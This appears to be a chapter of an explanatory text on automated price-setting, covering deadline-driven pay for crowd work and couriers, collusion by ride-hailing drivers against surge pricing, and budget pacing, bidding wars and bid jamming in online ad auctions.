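A buyer with a deadline can do better than raise its offer by a fixed factor after each failure. In *Finish Them!*, Gao and Parameswaran (2014) designed a program that sets the pay for a batch of crowd-work tasks based on the number of tasks and the time remaining. It uses past work to estimate how many workers arrive at each hour and what share of them accept at each price. The program starts at the deadline, where each unfinished task carries a penalty, and works backward to find the pay that minimizes the expected total cost for every combination of tasks and time left. The pay rises as the deadline approaches if no tasks are getting done, but falls when workers finish tasks faster than expected.

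The same method works for a single parcel. Suppose delivery is worth $100 to the firm, three rounds remain, and one new courier sees the offer in each round. The courier's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and a courier who refuses doesn't come back. In the last round the best offer is $50, which gains the firm $25 on average. One round earlier, the firm can still expect to gain that $25 if the courier refuses, so it should offer less, about $38. In the first round it should offer about $30.

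| Offers | Parcels delivered | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $30, $38, $50 | 78% | $48 |
| $37 in every round | 75% | $47 |
| $20, $40, $80 | 90% | $43 |

Doubling the offer gets the most parcels delivered, but the buyer pays too much for the last of them. The best rising schedule is only about $1 better than the best flat price, so most of the benefit here comes from asking three different couriers.

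Gao and Parameswaran found a bigger difference in a simulation based on Mechanical Turk records from January 2014. The buyer had 24 hours to get 200 two-minute tasks done. To be 99.9% sure of finishing on time, a buyer who never changed the price had to pay 16 cents a task. The program averaged between 12 and 12.5 cents, close to the theoretical minimum of about 12, because it paid extra only when few workers turned up, a risk that a fixed price has to cover from the start. The savings were larger for small batches and long deadlines.

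When Gao and Parameswaran gave the program mistaken estimates of how workers respond to pay, it raised its price as needed and still finished almost every task, while the fixed prices left tasks undone. It did badly on New Year's Day, when the number of workers differed from the usual pattern all day.

They then tested it with real workers, who judged whether each of 5,000 pairs of photographs showed the same athlete. The deadline was 14 hours. Over five trials, the program spent an average of $3.20 and finished in about six hours. Paying a fixed price cost $5 and took eight hours. Accuracy was around 90% in both cases, with no significant difference.

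This is good evidence that adjusting pay can save money, but weak evidence about raises near a deadline, since every trial ended about eight hours early. The comparison may also overstate the program's savings. Gao and Parameswaran tried only five fixed prices, and the one that cost $5 finished six hours ahead of the deadline, so a slightly lower price might have been enough. Every job paid 2 cents, and the program changed the price per pair of photographs by varying the number of pairs in a job from 10 to 50. Workers got nothing until they finished the whole job, and the largest jobs seemed to keep them working longer, which may explain some of the saving.

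The model also assumes that workers accept or decline a task without waiting for a raise. Gao and Parameswaran accept that some workers will learn to game the program, but expect most to be part-timers who won't see enough of it to notice a pattern. A courier who sees the same firm's parcel every afternoon could notice the pattern more easily.

With a fixed budget and no deadline, a buyer has little reason to raise pay. Gao and Parameswaran showed that the order in which a buyer offers a set of prices doesn't change the average number of workers who must arrive before the batch is done. A plan with at most two prices, both set at the start, is close to the best possible. In a simulation with 200 tasks and $25, such a plan took 23.2 hours on average, though it could take from 18 to 30. This result assumes that the buyer already knows how workers respond to each price, and a buyer who doesn't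 has to try several prices to find out.

### Setting the four numbers

The stopping price comes first because the other numbers depend on it. In the example below, a parcel is worth $100, has to leave within the hour, and could go by taxi for $70. Two couriers are usually free at this time of day.

1. **Stopping price.** Take the value of the purchase or the cost of the best alternative, whichever is lower. With the taxi available, the firm should never offer a courier more than $70. Because there are only two couriers, it should stop well short of that. If reservation prices are spread evenly from $10 upward, the best place to stop is halfway between $10 and $70, which is $40. With five or more independent couriers, it can set the limit closer to $70.

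2. **Interval.** Allow enough time in each round for people to see the offer and respond, and don't retry any faster than that. Ten minutes is enough here. If the firm has to book the taxi by the fortieth minute, it has time for four offers.

3. **Size of each raise.** Estimate the survival probability from jobs that the firm reposted at the same price, by counting how many were still open a round later. Suppose it is 0.5. Then decide which workers should have no reason to wait. If these are the ones whose reservation price is up to 80% of the offer, the cost-adjusted limit gives k = (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.5 = 1.2.

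4. **First offer.** Work back from the stopping price. Dividing $40 by 1.2 three times gives about $23, so the offers are $23, $28, $33 and $40. If the firm's records show that hardly anyone accepts $23, it should start higher and make fewer offers.

If the $40 offer fails, the program books the taxi. It has to do this every time, because couriers who have seen a $48 offer will no longer treat $40 as the final offer.

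When there is only one supplier, the survival probability may be 0.95 or more, and the same formula then allows raises of only about 1%. The buyer would do better to make one offer and keep to it, find more suppliers or ask for sealed bids.

The firm should also be ready to lower its first offer. If couriers take most jobs at $23 within a minute or two, it can make a first offer of $20 for the next job and see whether they still accept.

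## How drivers and couriers learned to hold out for more

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft have raised pay automatically for more than a decade, on a far larger scale than AutoMan. With surge pricing, the app raises the fare in an area that has too few drivers for the people requesting rides. Passengers pay a base fare, which depends on the distance and duration of the trip, plus a surge, much of which goes to the driver. The surge grows as the number of available drivers falls and disappears when enough drivers return.

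In the parcel example, the automated buyer raises its offer when the previous one lapses. Surge pricing raises the fare when too few drivers are on the app. The software counts a driver as missing whether he has gone home for the night or is sitting in the airport parking lot with his app switched off.

### Evidence that surge pricing works

*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, examines the end of a sold-out Ariana Grande concert at Madison Square Garden in New York on March 21, 2015. The number of people opening the Uber app nearby rose to as much as four times its level earlier that evening. Uber charged surge prices of 1.2 to 1.8 times the normal fare for 35 minutes of a 75-minute period. The number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. Passengers waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a ride didn't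 fall. Drivers earned $3,520 from trips that began in this period, and would have earned $3,078 from the same trips at normal fares.

On New Year's Eve a few months earlier, a fault had shut down surge pricing across New York for 26 minutes, starting at 1:24 a.m. Fares near Madison Square Garden dropped from 2.7 times the normal level to normal. The share of requests that ended in a ride fell steeply, and waiting times grew. The comparison is useful because the surge stopped by accident while demand was still high.

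The two cases are better evidence that surge pricing matches passengers to cars than that it gets more drivers to work. Drivers knew when the concert would end and may have come for the easy pickups, so Hall and colleagues don't claim that the surge caused the increase in drivers. They suggest in a footnote that drivers failed to respond to demand during the outage, but the fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working. The study also has close ties to Uber. Hall was its head of economic research and Kendrick was one of its data scientists. Nosko, a University of Chicago professor, took no payment from Uber but relied on its internal data.

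Three computer scientists with no such ties, Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, were more doubtful in 2015. They ran 43 copies of the Uber app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks and recorded the cars and prices it displayed. They found that surges attracted only a few new cars and did more to deter passengers. Most surges ended within about ten minutes, which gives a driver at home little time to respond. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) reports that later studies, some by Uber staff, found that surges do encourage drivers to work at busy times and move to busy places.

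### Switching off together

Drivers soon worked out that they could cause a surge themselves. Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analyzed 1,012 posts from the drivers' forum UberPeople. A summary by Warwick Business School quotes one driver telling others to "stay logged off until surge." Another warned that Uber would notice, and the first replied that the company already knew because it happened every week. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes a 2016 post about Los Angeles International Airport. The writer wanted drivers to take turns at the entrance with a sign telling colleagues to stay logged off until fares reached 2.5 times normal.

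Forum posts show that drivers understood the method, but they don't show how often drivers used it or whether it worked. The most direct evidence is from Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, D.C., where the local television station WJLA interviewed drivers in May 2019. According to its report, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, between 120 and 150 drivers gathered in the airport's ride-hailing lot, sometimes for hours, to wait for the evening rush. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two and switched them on again once the fare was high enough.

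One driver explained that drivers switched off their apps five minutes before a plane landed, which produced surges of $10, $12 and sometimes $19. In *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019), Lyft said that this behavior broke its rules and that drivers could lose their accounts for it. Uber said that the behavior was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it. A month later, Salon (2019) reported that drivers from across the country had told WJLA similar stories.

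The drivers said their pay no longer covered their expenses and accused Uber of keeping 35% to 40% of the fare. The app paid the same surge to drivers who couldn't afford to work at the base fare and to those who were holding out for more.

Collusion was easy at the airport, although AutoMan's designers thought it was infeasible on this scale. The drivers waited in one place, where they could talk and see who was cooperating. They knew when passengers would arrive, and the app showed them all the same rising price. They also had little to lose by switching off for two minutes, because most had no passenger.

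### Orders that pay more after each refusal

The food-delivery company DoorDash offers an order to a courier, and if she declines, offers it to another courier for slightly more. In April 2021 Bloomberg described a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, whose roughly 40,000 members urged each other to turn down any delivery that paid less than $7.

Yu and colleagues point out that DoorDash's rule assumes couriers know better than the company how unattractive an order is. The company's data may not show a long wait at a restaurant or a delivery to a fourth-floor apartment, and a string of refusals can reveal the problem. But a rule that responds to one person's refusal is easier to exploit than one that responds to a whole market.

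An airport driver who goes offline can collect the surge fare a few minutes later. When a DoorDash courier declines a $4 order, it usually goes to another courier for more money, and she loses the $4. She benefits only if enough other couriers also decline low offers. The firm's parcel program is more vulnerable to holding out than DoorDash, because it shows the higher offer to the same couriers who refused the lower one.

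### When switching off pays

*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to work out when drivers gain by withholding their service. Two drivers wait at the same place, and each can leave the app on or switch it off for a moment. If both stay on, they share the customers at the base fare. If one switches off, the fare rises and the driver who stayed on takes the first customer at the higher price, while the other switches back on and serves the second customer, if there is one. If both switch off, the fare rises to its maximum, and they return in time to share the customers at that fare.

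The table applies their formula to a base fare of $16 and shows what each driver earns on average.

| Customers | Maximum surge | Both stay on | Stays on while the other switches off | Switches off while the other stays on | Both switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $8 | $16 | $0 | $13 |
| 1 | $20 | $8 | $16 | $0 | $18 |
| 2 | $10 | $16 | $21 | $21 | $26 |

With one customer and a maximum surge of $10, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. They would earn $13 each if both switched off, but each does better by staying on, whatever the other does. A maximum surge of $20 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other side cooperates too. A driver earns $18 if both switch off, $16 if only his colleague does, and nothing if only he does.

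With two customers, each driver is sure of a passenger, so switching off earns him $5 more whatever the other does, and neither needs to trust the other. With a maximum surge of $10, the formula gives a prisoner's dilemma when the two drivers have an average of up to about 1.48 customers between them. From there to about 1.67 the game is a stag hunt, and above that both drivers are certain to switch off.

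These results assume that passengers will pay any fare. Schröder and colleagues found that drivers gain from withholding under fewer conditions when passengers give up as the fare rises, because a driver who goes offline may return to find no passengers left. Drivers also have to get back online before the fare falls. Waiting is easier for a courier watching the firm's parcel, because the program keeps its higher offer open until someone takes it.

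In a large group, each driver is more tempted to stay online and let the others go offline. Schröder and colleagues also modeled an airport with 160 drivers, two ride requests a minute and an average round trip of 30 minutes. If everyone stays online, about 100 drivers are waiting at any time, the fare stays at $16 and each driver earns $12 an hour. The drivers do best as a group if about 57% of them are offline. The fare is then $27.14, and average earnings rise by a fifth to $14.39 an hour.

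Not every driver would earn that average. One who never switches off would earn about $33 an hour at the higher fare, while one who is always offline would earn nothing, so the simulated drivers take turns. Nobody stays offline for more than 20 minutes, and anyone who has helped to cause a surge must serve a customer before joining another. Under these rules, the fare repeatedly jumps for a short time and drops back, much as it did at Reagan National. The simulation shows that withholding alone can produce this pattern, but not how common withholding is, because Schröder and colleagues chose some of the settings so that surges would occur.

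### Looking for the same pattern in other cities

Schröder and colleagues looked for withholding in real prices by collecting about 28 million price estimates from Uber between May 31 and June 25, 2019. Their program checked 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents, each every 2 to 30 seconds. Uber doesn't publish how many drivers are online, so the researchers had to infer withholding from prices.

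They began with Reagan National, where drivers had admitted to it. They used Uber's per-mile and per-minute charges to calculate the base fare to Washington's Union Station, and treated the rest of the price as the surge. At rush hour the surge lasted for hours, which heavy traffic could explain, since each trip took drivers longer. But on June 4 it also jumped repeatedly between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., by about $10 for around 20 minutes each time.

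The number of seats on arriving planes, a rough measure of demand, explained little of this. Its correlation with the surge that evening was at most 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Uber's premium service had almost no surges over the same 24 hours. Schröder and colleagues concluded that changes in the number of available drivers caused most of the short surges.

To compare Reagan National with other places, they divided each route's fare by the base fare and measured how much the result changed from minute to minute. They fitted two bell curves to these changes, a narrow one for the slow drift caused by traffic and a wide one for sudden surges. The width of the second curve shows how strong the surges are, and the share of changes in it shows how frequent they are. Brussels and Johannesburg had no real surges, while San Francisco had strong but infrequent ones. Warsaw, Montreal,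 Chicago, Chennai and two places in New York resembled Reagan National on both measures.

This is reasonable evidence that Washington was not unique, but it is far from direct proof that drivers were withholding service. The locations didn't separate into clear groups, and the method also picked out Los Angeles and Lisbon, where the price charts showed no run of strong, frequent surges. All 12 train stations had fairly strong surges, which a trainload of passengers could cause without any action by drivers. The pricing software may also create swings by itself. Daniel Freund and Garrett van Ryzin found that a system that switches between a high price and a low one can produce cycles in the number of drivers even when nobody is acting strategically. Schröder and colleagues call withholding a likely explanation in the other cities but accept that their results don't prove it.

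### Why drivers can lose by holding out together

Yu and colleagues model one part of a city where drivers and passengers keep arriving and the app changes the price gradually. In the model, all the drivers go offline when the price falls to a lower threshold and come back when it climbs to an upper one. Yu and colleagues prove that this can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver gains by changing his own behavior while the others stick to theirs. A driver who came online early would be the only one available, so the app would send him on long drives to reach passengers. A driver who went offline early would have to wait longer for the next peak.

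Their main example is easier to follow in dollars and minutes. Suppose one driver and five possible passengers arrive each minute. The most each passenger would pay beyond the driver's basic costs is spread evenly from $0 to $20. A steady price of $16 attracts one passenger a minute, enough to keep every driver busy. If the drivers instead go offline at $6 and return at $18, and the app moves the price by $2 a minute, each cycle then takes 12 minutes and the drivers are offline for half of it.

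When the drivers all return at $18, only one passenger every two minutes is willing to pay. With so many drivers idle, the app cuts the price, and most of them find passengers only after it has fallen. The average price is $10.50. After subtracting the cost of their time, drivers earn $3.22 each, compared with $14.65 at the steady price. In a second example, where the price rises twice as fast as it falls, they lose about half of their gain.

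Passengers as a group are better off in both examples because the average price is lower. This result looks more favorable than it should because the model assumes that a passenger who finds no driver leaves at once and loses nothing by waiting. The combined gain to drivers and passengers falls by more than half in the first example and by about a third in the second.

Yu and colleagues prove that drivers lose from such cycles whenever the market is dense enough, meaning that drivers are usually close to passengers. If prices rise and fall at the same speed, drivers lose when ride requests would less than double in response to a discount equal to the cost of a typical pickup, counting both the driver's time and the passenger's. In a busy city, where a pickup takes a few minutes, that discount would be small and demand very unlikely to double.

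The simulated airport drivers in Schröder and colleagues' study gained a fifth from withholding, mainly because their alternative was worse than that of the drivers in Yu and colleagues' model. If they hadn't withheld, they would have waited 50 minutes for each ride, while the drivers in Yu and colleagues' model gave up a steady price that already kept them busy. The airport drivers also had a minimum fare of $16, so their price couldn't drop below that after a surge. The crowded lot at Reagan National looks more like Schröder and colleagues' airport. Neither study measured what real drivers earned, so the drivers who talked to WJLA may have noticed the $19 surges and overlooked the cheaper rides and longer waits.

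A cycle can continue even when it hurts both the drivers and the buyer, because no single driver can end it by behaving differently.

### Comparing the remedies

Yu and colleagues recommend setting a floor below which the app's price can't fall. In the example where the price rises and falls at the same speed, drivers work only half the time, so while online they must serve passengers at twice the steady rate, or the queue of drivers grows with every cycle. Demand doubles only if the price falls to $12. Any floor between $12 and the steady price of $16 therefore keeps the drivers from clearing the queue, and the cycle can't repeat. If the price rises twice as fast as it falls, the floor has to be above $14. The proof covers only drivers who use fixed thresholds, and it assumes that the app has correct figures for how many drivers and passengers are arriving.

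For the firm with the parcel, the closest equivalent is a higher first offer. If the firm usually ends up paying $35, couriers gain much less by waiting when it starts at $30 than when it starts at $20. But a $30 start overpays the couriers who would have come for $20, so the firm needs to know roughly where the price usually settles.

Slower raises also make waiting less attractive. According to Yu and colleagues, they eliminate the incentive to wait only if the price rises more slowly than the driver's cost of waiting. For a driver who makes $20 an hour, this cost is about 33 cents a minute. Raises that slow wouldn't let Uber respond to the end of a concert, but they could work for a firm whose parcel can wait until tomorrow. A courier with the same hourly earnings would lose money by sitting idle for raises of up to about $3 every ten minutes, even if she were certain that nobody else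 would take the job. A raise from $20 to $40 in ten minutes, however, would pay her $2 for every minute she waits. A courier who can do other jobs in the meantime loses almost nothing by waiting, so slower raises do little to discourage her.

Additive bonuses can also discourage drivers from refusing short trips. Uber's older surge multiplied the whole fare, so a surge of 1.6 added $4.80 to an $8 trip and $24 to a $40 trip. Its newer surge adds roughly the same amount to every trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh show that under the multiplied surge, a driver can earn more by refusing short trips, because a short trip brings in very little extra money and the surge may be over by the time the trip ends. In their calculations, an additive surge made every trip worth accepting in a much wider range of realistic conditions than a multiplied one did. Multiplying the fare worked better only when the surge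 lasted most of the day.

Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the idea on trips from early 2017 on RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing service in Texas. They recalculated what drivers would have earned with an additive surge and found that it made short and long trips closer in value to drivers. This was only a simulation. RideAustin never tried the additive surge, and drivers might have behaved differently if it had. Nazerzadeh worked for both Uber and the University of Southern California, and the research helped shape Uber's new design.

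The analysis concerns drivers who refuse trips on their own, and an additive surge may do nothing to stop them from switching off together. The drivers at Reagan National described their surges in dollars, which suggests that they were already receiving additive ones. Garg and Nazerzadeh also found that if surges pay far more than ordinary times, no way of pricing ordinary trips will persuade drivers to accept them all. Similarly, a parcel program that raises its offer from $20 to $80 gives couriers a stronger reason to refuse $20 than one that stops at $40.

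Penalties such as Lyft's threat to close accounts only work if the company can tell a driver who is holding out from one who is taking a break. Zalmanson told Youn and Theodorou that only the company has the data to do this with anything close to certainty. A firm buying deliveries has much less data, and a courier who ignores its offer has broken no rule. Penalties for declining trips can even help to keep a group of drivers offline. Yu and colleagues explain that a driver who goes back online before the others risks being sent on long pickups, which he would be penalized for declining. He would have more reason to come back early if the app let him turn down distant passengers and accept nearby ones. Yu and colleagues still advise against allowing this, because frequent refusals make the service less reliable for passengers.

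Another approach is to make a separate offer to each courier. Yu and colleagues note that once drivers have agreed on their thresholds, the only signal they need is the surge shown in the app. If every driver sees a different price, they lose that signal. Uber has moved in this direction in much of the United States by showing drivers the pay for each trip before they accept it. Drivers can still compare screenshots, and a shared minimum of $7 was enough for members of #DeclineNow to coordinate, whatever each was offered.

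Different prices for the same job also attract complaints. Consumer Reports found that passengers who requested similar rides at about the same time often saw different prices. On one route in Minneapolis the difference was 50%, according to *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*, a statement from the office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal. Four members of Congress asked Uber and Lyft to explain. The companies say that they don't personalize base fares and that market conditions explain the differences. Consumer Reports didn't look at drivers' pay, but a buyer that offers one courier $20 and another $30 for the same parcel should expect similar questions.

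The ride-hailing companies tried capping the surge after the reports from Reagan National, but Schröder and colleagues judge a cap ineffective. In their model of a large group, halving the maximum surge halves the amount each missing driver adds to the fare. Twice as many drivers then switch off, and the fare ends up where it was. A cap can even encourage withholding if passengers are sensitive to price. Very high fares drive them away, which makes switching off risky, and a cap reduces that risk.

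Their argument is strongest when the cap is high. In the airport simulation, the drivers' preferred surge was about $11, so a strict limit of $5 would stop them from getting it however many switched off. Caps also have some effect in the two-driver game. With one customer, lowering the maximum surge from $20 to $10 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so the drivers no longer have a stable way to cooperate. With two customers, they still switch off, but a lower cap reduces what they gain.

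Schröder and colleagues prefer to give passengers alternatives, such as shared rides and better public transport. The $70 taxi likewise gives the firm an alternative.

### Whether the gains last

A group that holds out for more has trouble getting every member to stick to the agreement. In the airport simulation, a driver can earn $33 an hour by staying online while most of the others withhold their service. Drivers at Reagan National could see who was cheating, but couriers spread across a city can't, and a new courier may never have heard of the agreement.

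A few newcomers can make a large difference to #DeclineNow. Suppose an order starts at $3 and gains 25 cents with each refusal, so that 16 couriers in a row must decline it before the pay reaches $7. If 95% of couriers refuse anything lower, the pay reaches $7 on 44% of orders. If 80% refuse, it does so on less than 3%. The group's members said they had raised pay in some areas, but nobody outside DoorDash can check this without the company's records. A rise in pay could also have come from a shortage of couriers or an increase in orders.

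Even if all the drivers cooperate, newcomers can cancel their gains. The drivers at the simulated airport earn a combined $1,920 an hour when they don't hold out and about $2,300 when they do. If the higher pay attracts 32 more drivers, 192 people share the larger sum and each is back to $12 an hour. Passengers still pay $27 instead of $16, and nearly three in ten of those who would have taken a ride at $16 go without. A buyer's costs may likewise stay high after holding out stops making its couriers better off, because the extra money may be split among more couriers waiting for work.

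Most of the evidence on withholding dates from 2015 to 2022, and both pay systems and drivers' organizations have changed since then. In May 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers in Massachusetts certified the first statewide ride-hailing union, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. A union can demand higher pay openly, without relying on every driver in a parking lot to turn off the app at the right moment. If it wins a minimum rate that drivers consider fair, that rate could work much like Yu and colleagues' price floor, giving drivers less to gain from causing a surge. If negotiations fail, the companies will face drivers who are much better organized than those at Reagan National were.

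## Automated bidding for advertisements

While a web page loads, an auction often decides which advertisement appears on it. An advertiser may enter thousands of these auctions an hour, so software places the bids. The company that runs the auction can record every bid and use those records to decide what to charge. A single rival can also raise an advertiser's costs alone, whereas Uber drivers had to cooperate to push up the fare.

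### How an ad auction charges

The highest bidder usually wins, but the price depends on the type of auction. If the two highest bids are $15 and $12, the winner pays $15 in a first-price auction and $12 in a second-price auction. The website's owner, called the publisher, can also set a floor, the lowest price it will accept. With a floor of $14, the winner of the second-price auction would pay $14.

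Suppose the firm advertises online, and each click on its ad is worth $2 to it. In a second-price auction its best bid is $2. The price depends on the other bidders, so a lower bid wouldn't reduce it and could lose the firm a click that would have cost only $1.50. In a first-price auction a $2 bid gains the firm nothing, so it has to bid less and guess how much less. Search engines sell several places on a page, and in many of their auctions each advertiser pays roughly the bid of the advertiser below. A cheap second place can then be a better deal than an expensive first place, so bidding the full value isn't always best.

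### How pacing works

Pacing automatically adjusts bids so that a budget is spent at a planned rate. If the firm has $240 for the day, a simple plan is to spend $10 an hour. The program raises its bids to win more auctions when spending falls behind the plan, and lowers them when spending runs ahead. Unlike the parcel program, it can lower its bids later, so one lost auction doesn't commit it to a higher price.

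Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur analyzed a pacing rule for second-price auctions in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (2019). The program bids

b = v / (1 + μ)

and after each auction it replaces μ with

μ − ε(ρ − z), but never less than 0 or more than a fixed maximum.

Here v is the ad's value to the firm, and μ determines how far the bid falls below that value. The firm plans to spend ρ per auction and has just paid z (zero if it lost), and ε sets the size of each adjustment.

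If a click is worth $2, the firm plans to spend 50 cents per auction, μ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the program bids $1.60. If it loses, μ falls to 0.20 and the next bid is $1.67. If it wins and pays $1.20, which is 70 cents more than planned, μ rises to 0.32 and the next bid is $1.52. After five losses in a row from the start, μ reaches zero and the bid reaches its ceiling of $2, the value of the click, where it stays if the firm keeps losing.

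Balseiro and Gur proved that this kind of rule does almost as well as possible over a long run of auctions if rivals' bids follow the same random pattern throughout. That assumption excludes a rival who studies the firm's bids and responds to them. If rivals can bid in any way, the rule still matches the best guarantee any strategy can offer, but that guarantee is weaker because the firm can't know whether to save money for cheaper clicks later.

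When every advertiser uses the rule, their bids settle, although *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) notes that the proof needs additional convexity assumptions about how spending responds to changes in the bids. In markets with many auctions and competitors, an advertiser then gains almost nothing by switching to another strategy.

Bids may never settle in a real market, but Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, found a guarantee that holds whether or not they do. If all advertisers use this type of pacing, the ads they win have a combined value at least half that of the best possible allocation, counting each advertiser's value only up to its budget. The result covers first-price and second-price auctions, even when many advertisers want the same viewers at the same time. Because the guarantee is for advertisers as a group, one of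 them could still do badly. The paper separately bounds how far an individual advertiser can fall short of the best sequence of paced bids.

First-price auctions are harder because the firm pays whatever it bids. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) points out that multiplying every value by the same number is no longer the best strategy there. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) offers a bidding rule that learns how rivals bid over the course of the auctions. Its total shortfall against the best strategy grows with the square root of the number of auctions if the program sees the highest rival bid every time, and somewhat faster if it sees only some of those bids. In both cases, the average shortfall per auction shrinks toward zero.

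### A controller that keeps raising through an outage

A cruder program could raise its bid by 10% for every hour in which spending is behind plan. Suppose a fault on the ad platform stops all of the firm's ads for 12 hours. The firm spends nothing, so the program raises its bid every hour, and when the ads return the bid is 1.1¹², or about 3.1, times its starting level. After a 24-hour outage it would be 9.8 times the starting level, and after a 48-hour weekend outage 97 times.

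The bid also takes time to come down. Suppose the firm normally gets ten clicks an hour, pays its full bid for each, and the program reverses one raise every hour. Over the 12 hours after the outage, the firm pays $235 for 120 clicks that would normally cost $120. The total would probably be higher, since a $3.14 bid wins more clicks than a $1 bid. A program that tracks the day's total spending could overspend even more. Spending would be $120 behind plan when the outage ended, so the program might keep raising the bid even with the ads running normally.

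Engineers call this integrator windup. An integrator is the part of a controller that adds up past errors, such as the hours in which a campaign has underspent. If an oven's heater is unplugged, the controller keeps adding to its heat setting while the oven is cold, and the oven overheats when someone plugs the heater back in.

The standard remedy is to freeze the controller whenever its output can't affect the result. In an ad campaign, the program holds the bid steady when the ad has entered no auctions, or when the platform reports an outage, a declined card or a rejected ad. Once the fault clears, the program resumes from its last bid before the fault. It also needs a rule for the unspent $120, such as spreading it evenly over the remaining hours or not spending it.

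The program can tell when to freeze the bid by counting the auctions the ad enters. If the ad enters 5,000 auctions and wins none, the bid may well be too low, but if it enters none, a higher bid can't help. Balseiro and Gur's rule adjusts the bid once per auction instead of once per hour, so a complete outage leaves the bid unchanged. The rule will still wrongly raise the bid if the program records each rejected ad as a lost auction, the same mistake as treating a faulty payment as a refusal. Even then, the bid can't rise above $2, because μ can't fall below zero.

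### Bidding wars that start over

Two working programs can also drive up each other's bids. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied bids on 1,000 of the most popular search terms at Overture, a search-advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003. The data ran from June 2002 to June 2003, when Overture generally charged advertisers the amount they bid. Some advertisers used a program that raised a bid one cent at a time to reach the highest available place, up to a maximum the advertiser had set.

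Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to advertiser A and 80 cents to advertiser B. They outbid each other by a cent at a time until B bids 61 cents. A can't profitably go higher, and second place costs less, so A drops to the minimum bid of 5 cents. B then needs to bid only 6 cents to stay on top, and the climb begins again. On a chart, the bids form a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most search terms and most of the year.

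These bidding wars can be cheap for advertisers. If the price spends equal time at every step between 5 and 60 cents, it averages 32.5 cents. With a single advertising place, a second-price auction would charge the 80-cent advertiser 60 cents for every click, but it would give that advertiser the place all the time, whereas in the cycle the advertiser holds it only about half the time. The advertiser could end the cycle by staying at 61 cents, but would then pay that price for every click.

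Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes from the others. Advertisers gain nothing by misstating their value in such an auction, so they have no reason to bid in cycles.

| Search terms | Average VCG revenue compared with Overture's actual revenue | Median |
|---|---|---|
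| All | 34% lower | 32% lower |
| Those with at least 10 bidders on average | 7% higher | 6% higher |

Overture's auction seems to have collected less than a VCG auction would have on the busiest terms, and more on most others. The true VCG figures are probably higher than these estimates, because Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value, and some would have paid more. They also assumed that advertisers in a VCG auction would bid their true values. They thought the busy terms were a better guide to the future because the number of bidders on valuable terms was growing.

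The contests continued after the move to auctions based on second prices. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes. On both sites, an advertiser's median stay on top was 14 minutes. Two websites swapped first place on Yahoo for "mesothelioma," a cancer linked to asbestos that often leads to lawsuits. For "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser repeatedly took the top place and lost it about seven minutes later, probably to a faster program. The bids were hidden, so a technical cause is possible, but what a click is worth to an advertiser is unlikely to change every 15 minutes.

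Edelman and Ostrovsky doubted that limiting advertisers to a few bid changes a day would stop strategic bidding. They warned that the limit could slow advertisers' response to real changes and make collusion easier.

Overture's cycles stayed harmless because each advertiser set a maximum bid. Without those limits, two programs that each bid a cent more than the other would never have stopped. Whether prices can run away like this depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a price grows in each round of reactions by all the programs.

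### Rivals who bid just below

In a second-price auction, a rival can raise a firm's costs without trying to win, a tactic search marketers call bid jamming. Suppose the firm bids $2 per click for the top place on a search page, and a click is worth only 80 cents to the rival. The firm pays 80 cents if the rival bids that much, but $1.99 if the rival bids $1.99. Either way, the rival stays in second place and pays the third-highest bid.

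The rival benefits when the firm has a fixed budget. At 80 cents a click, $240 buys 300 clicks, but at $1.99 it buys only 120. Once the firm has spent its budget, the rival can take the top place for the rest of the day at a much lower price.

The rival risks a loss, because if the firm lowers its bid to $1.98, the rival wins first place and pays $1.98 for clicks worth 80 cents. A program that always raises its bid after losing first place gives up this defense, because it soon bids more than $1.99 and pays the inflated price again. Under Balseiro and Gur's rule, paying more than planned raises μ and lowers the next bid, so the firm would often bid below the rival without anyone having to notice the tactic.

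### Floors set from a buyer's own bids

The company that runs the auction can learn from bids too. In a second-price auction, a winning bid shows how much more the advertiser would have paid. In *Smarter optimizations to support a healthier programmatic market*, Bellack (2016) announced that Google would use past data to set publishers' price floors automatically on its ad exchange. Google had often seen a gap of more than 50% between what a buyer bid and what it paid. In experiments covering about 15% of transactions, the new floors raised publishers' revenue by over 5%. Digiday's *Google sweetens deal for publishers with dynamic price floors* describes a test of floors that changed in real time based on past bids.

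A group of states led by Texas later sued Google and gave a more hostile account of this program, called Reserve Price Optimization. In their example, a publisher sets a floor of $10 and three advertisers bid $15, $12 and $11. The highest bidder wins and pays $12. The next time a similar ad space is auctioned, Google gives the three advertisers personal floors of $14.90, $11.90 and $10.90. If the first advertiser bids $15 again, it pays $14.90. The states alleged that Google had started the program in 2015 without telling publishers or advertisers, had publicly denied plans for changing floors, and had gained $250 million a year in revenue from the program.

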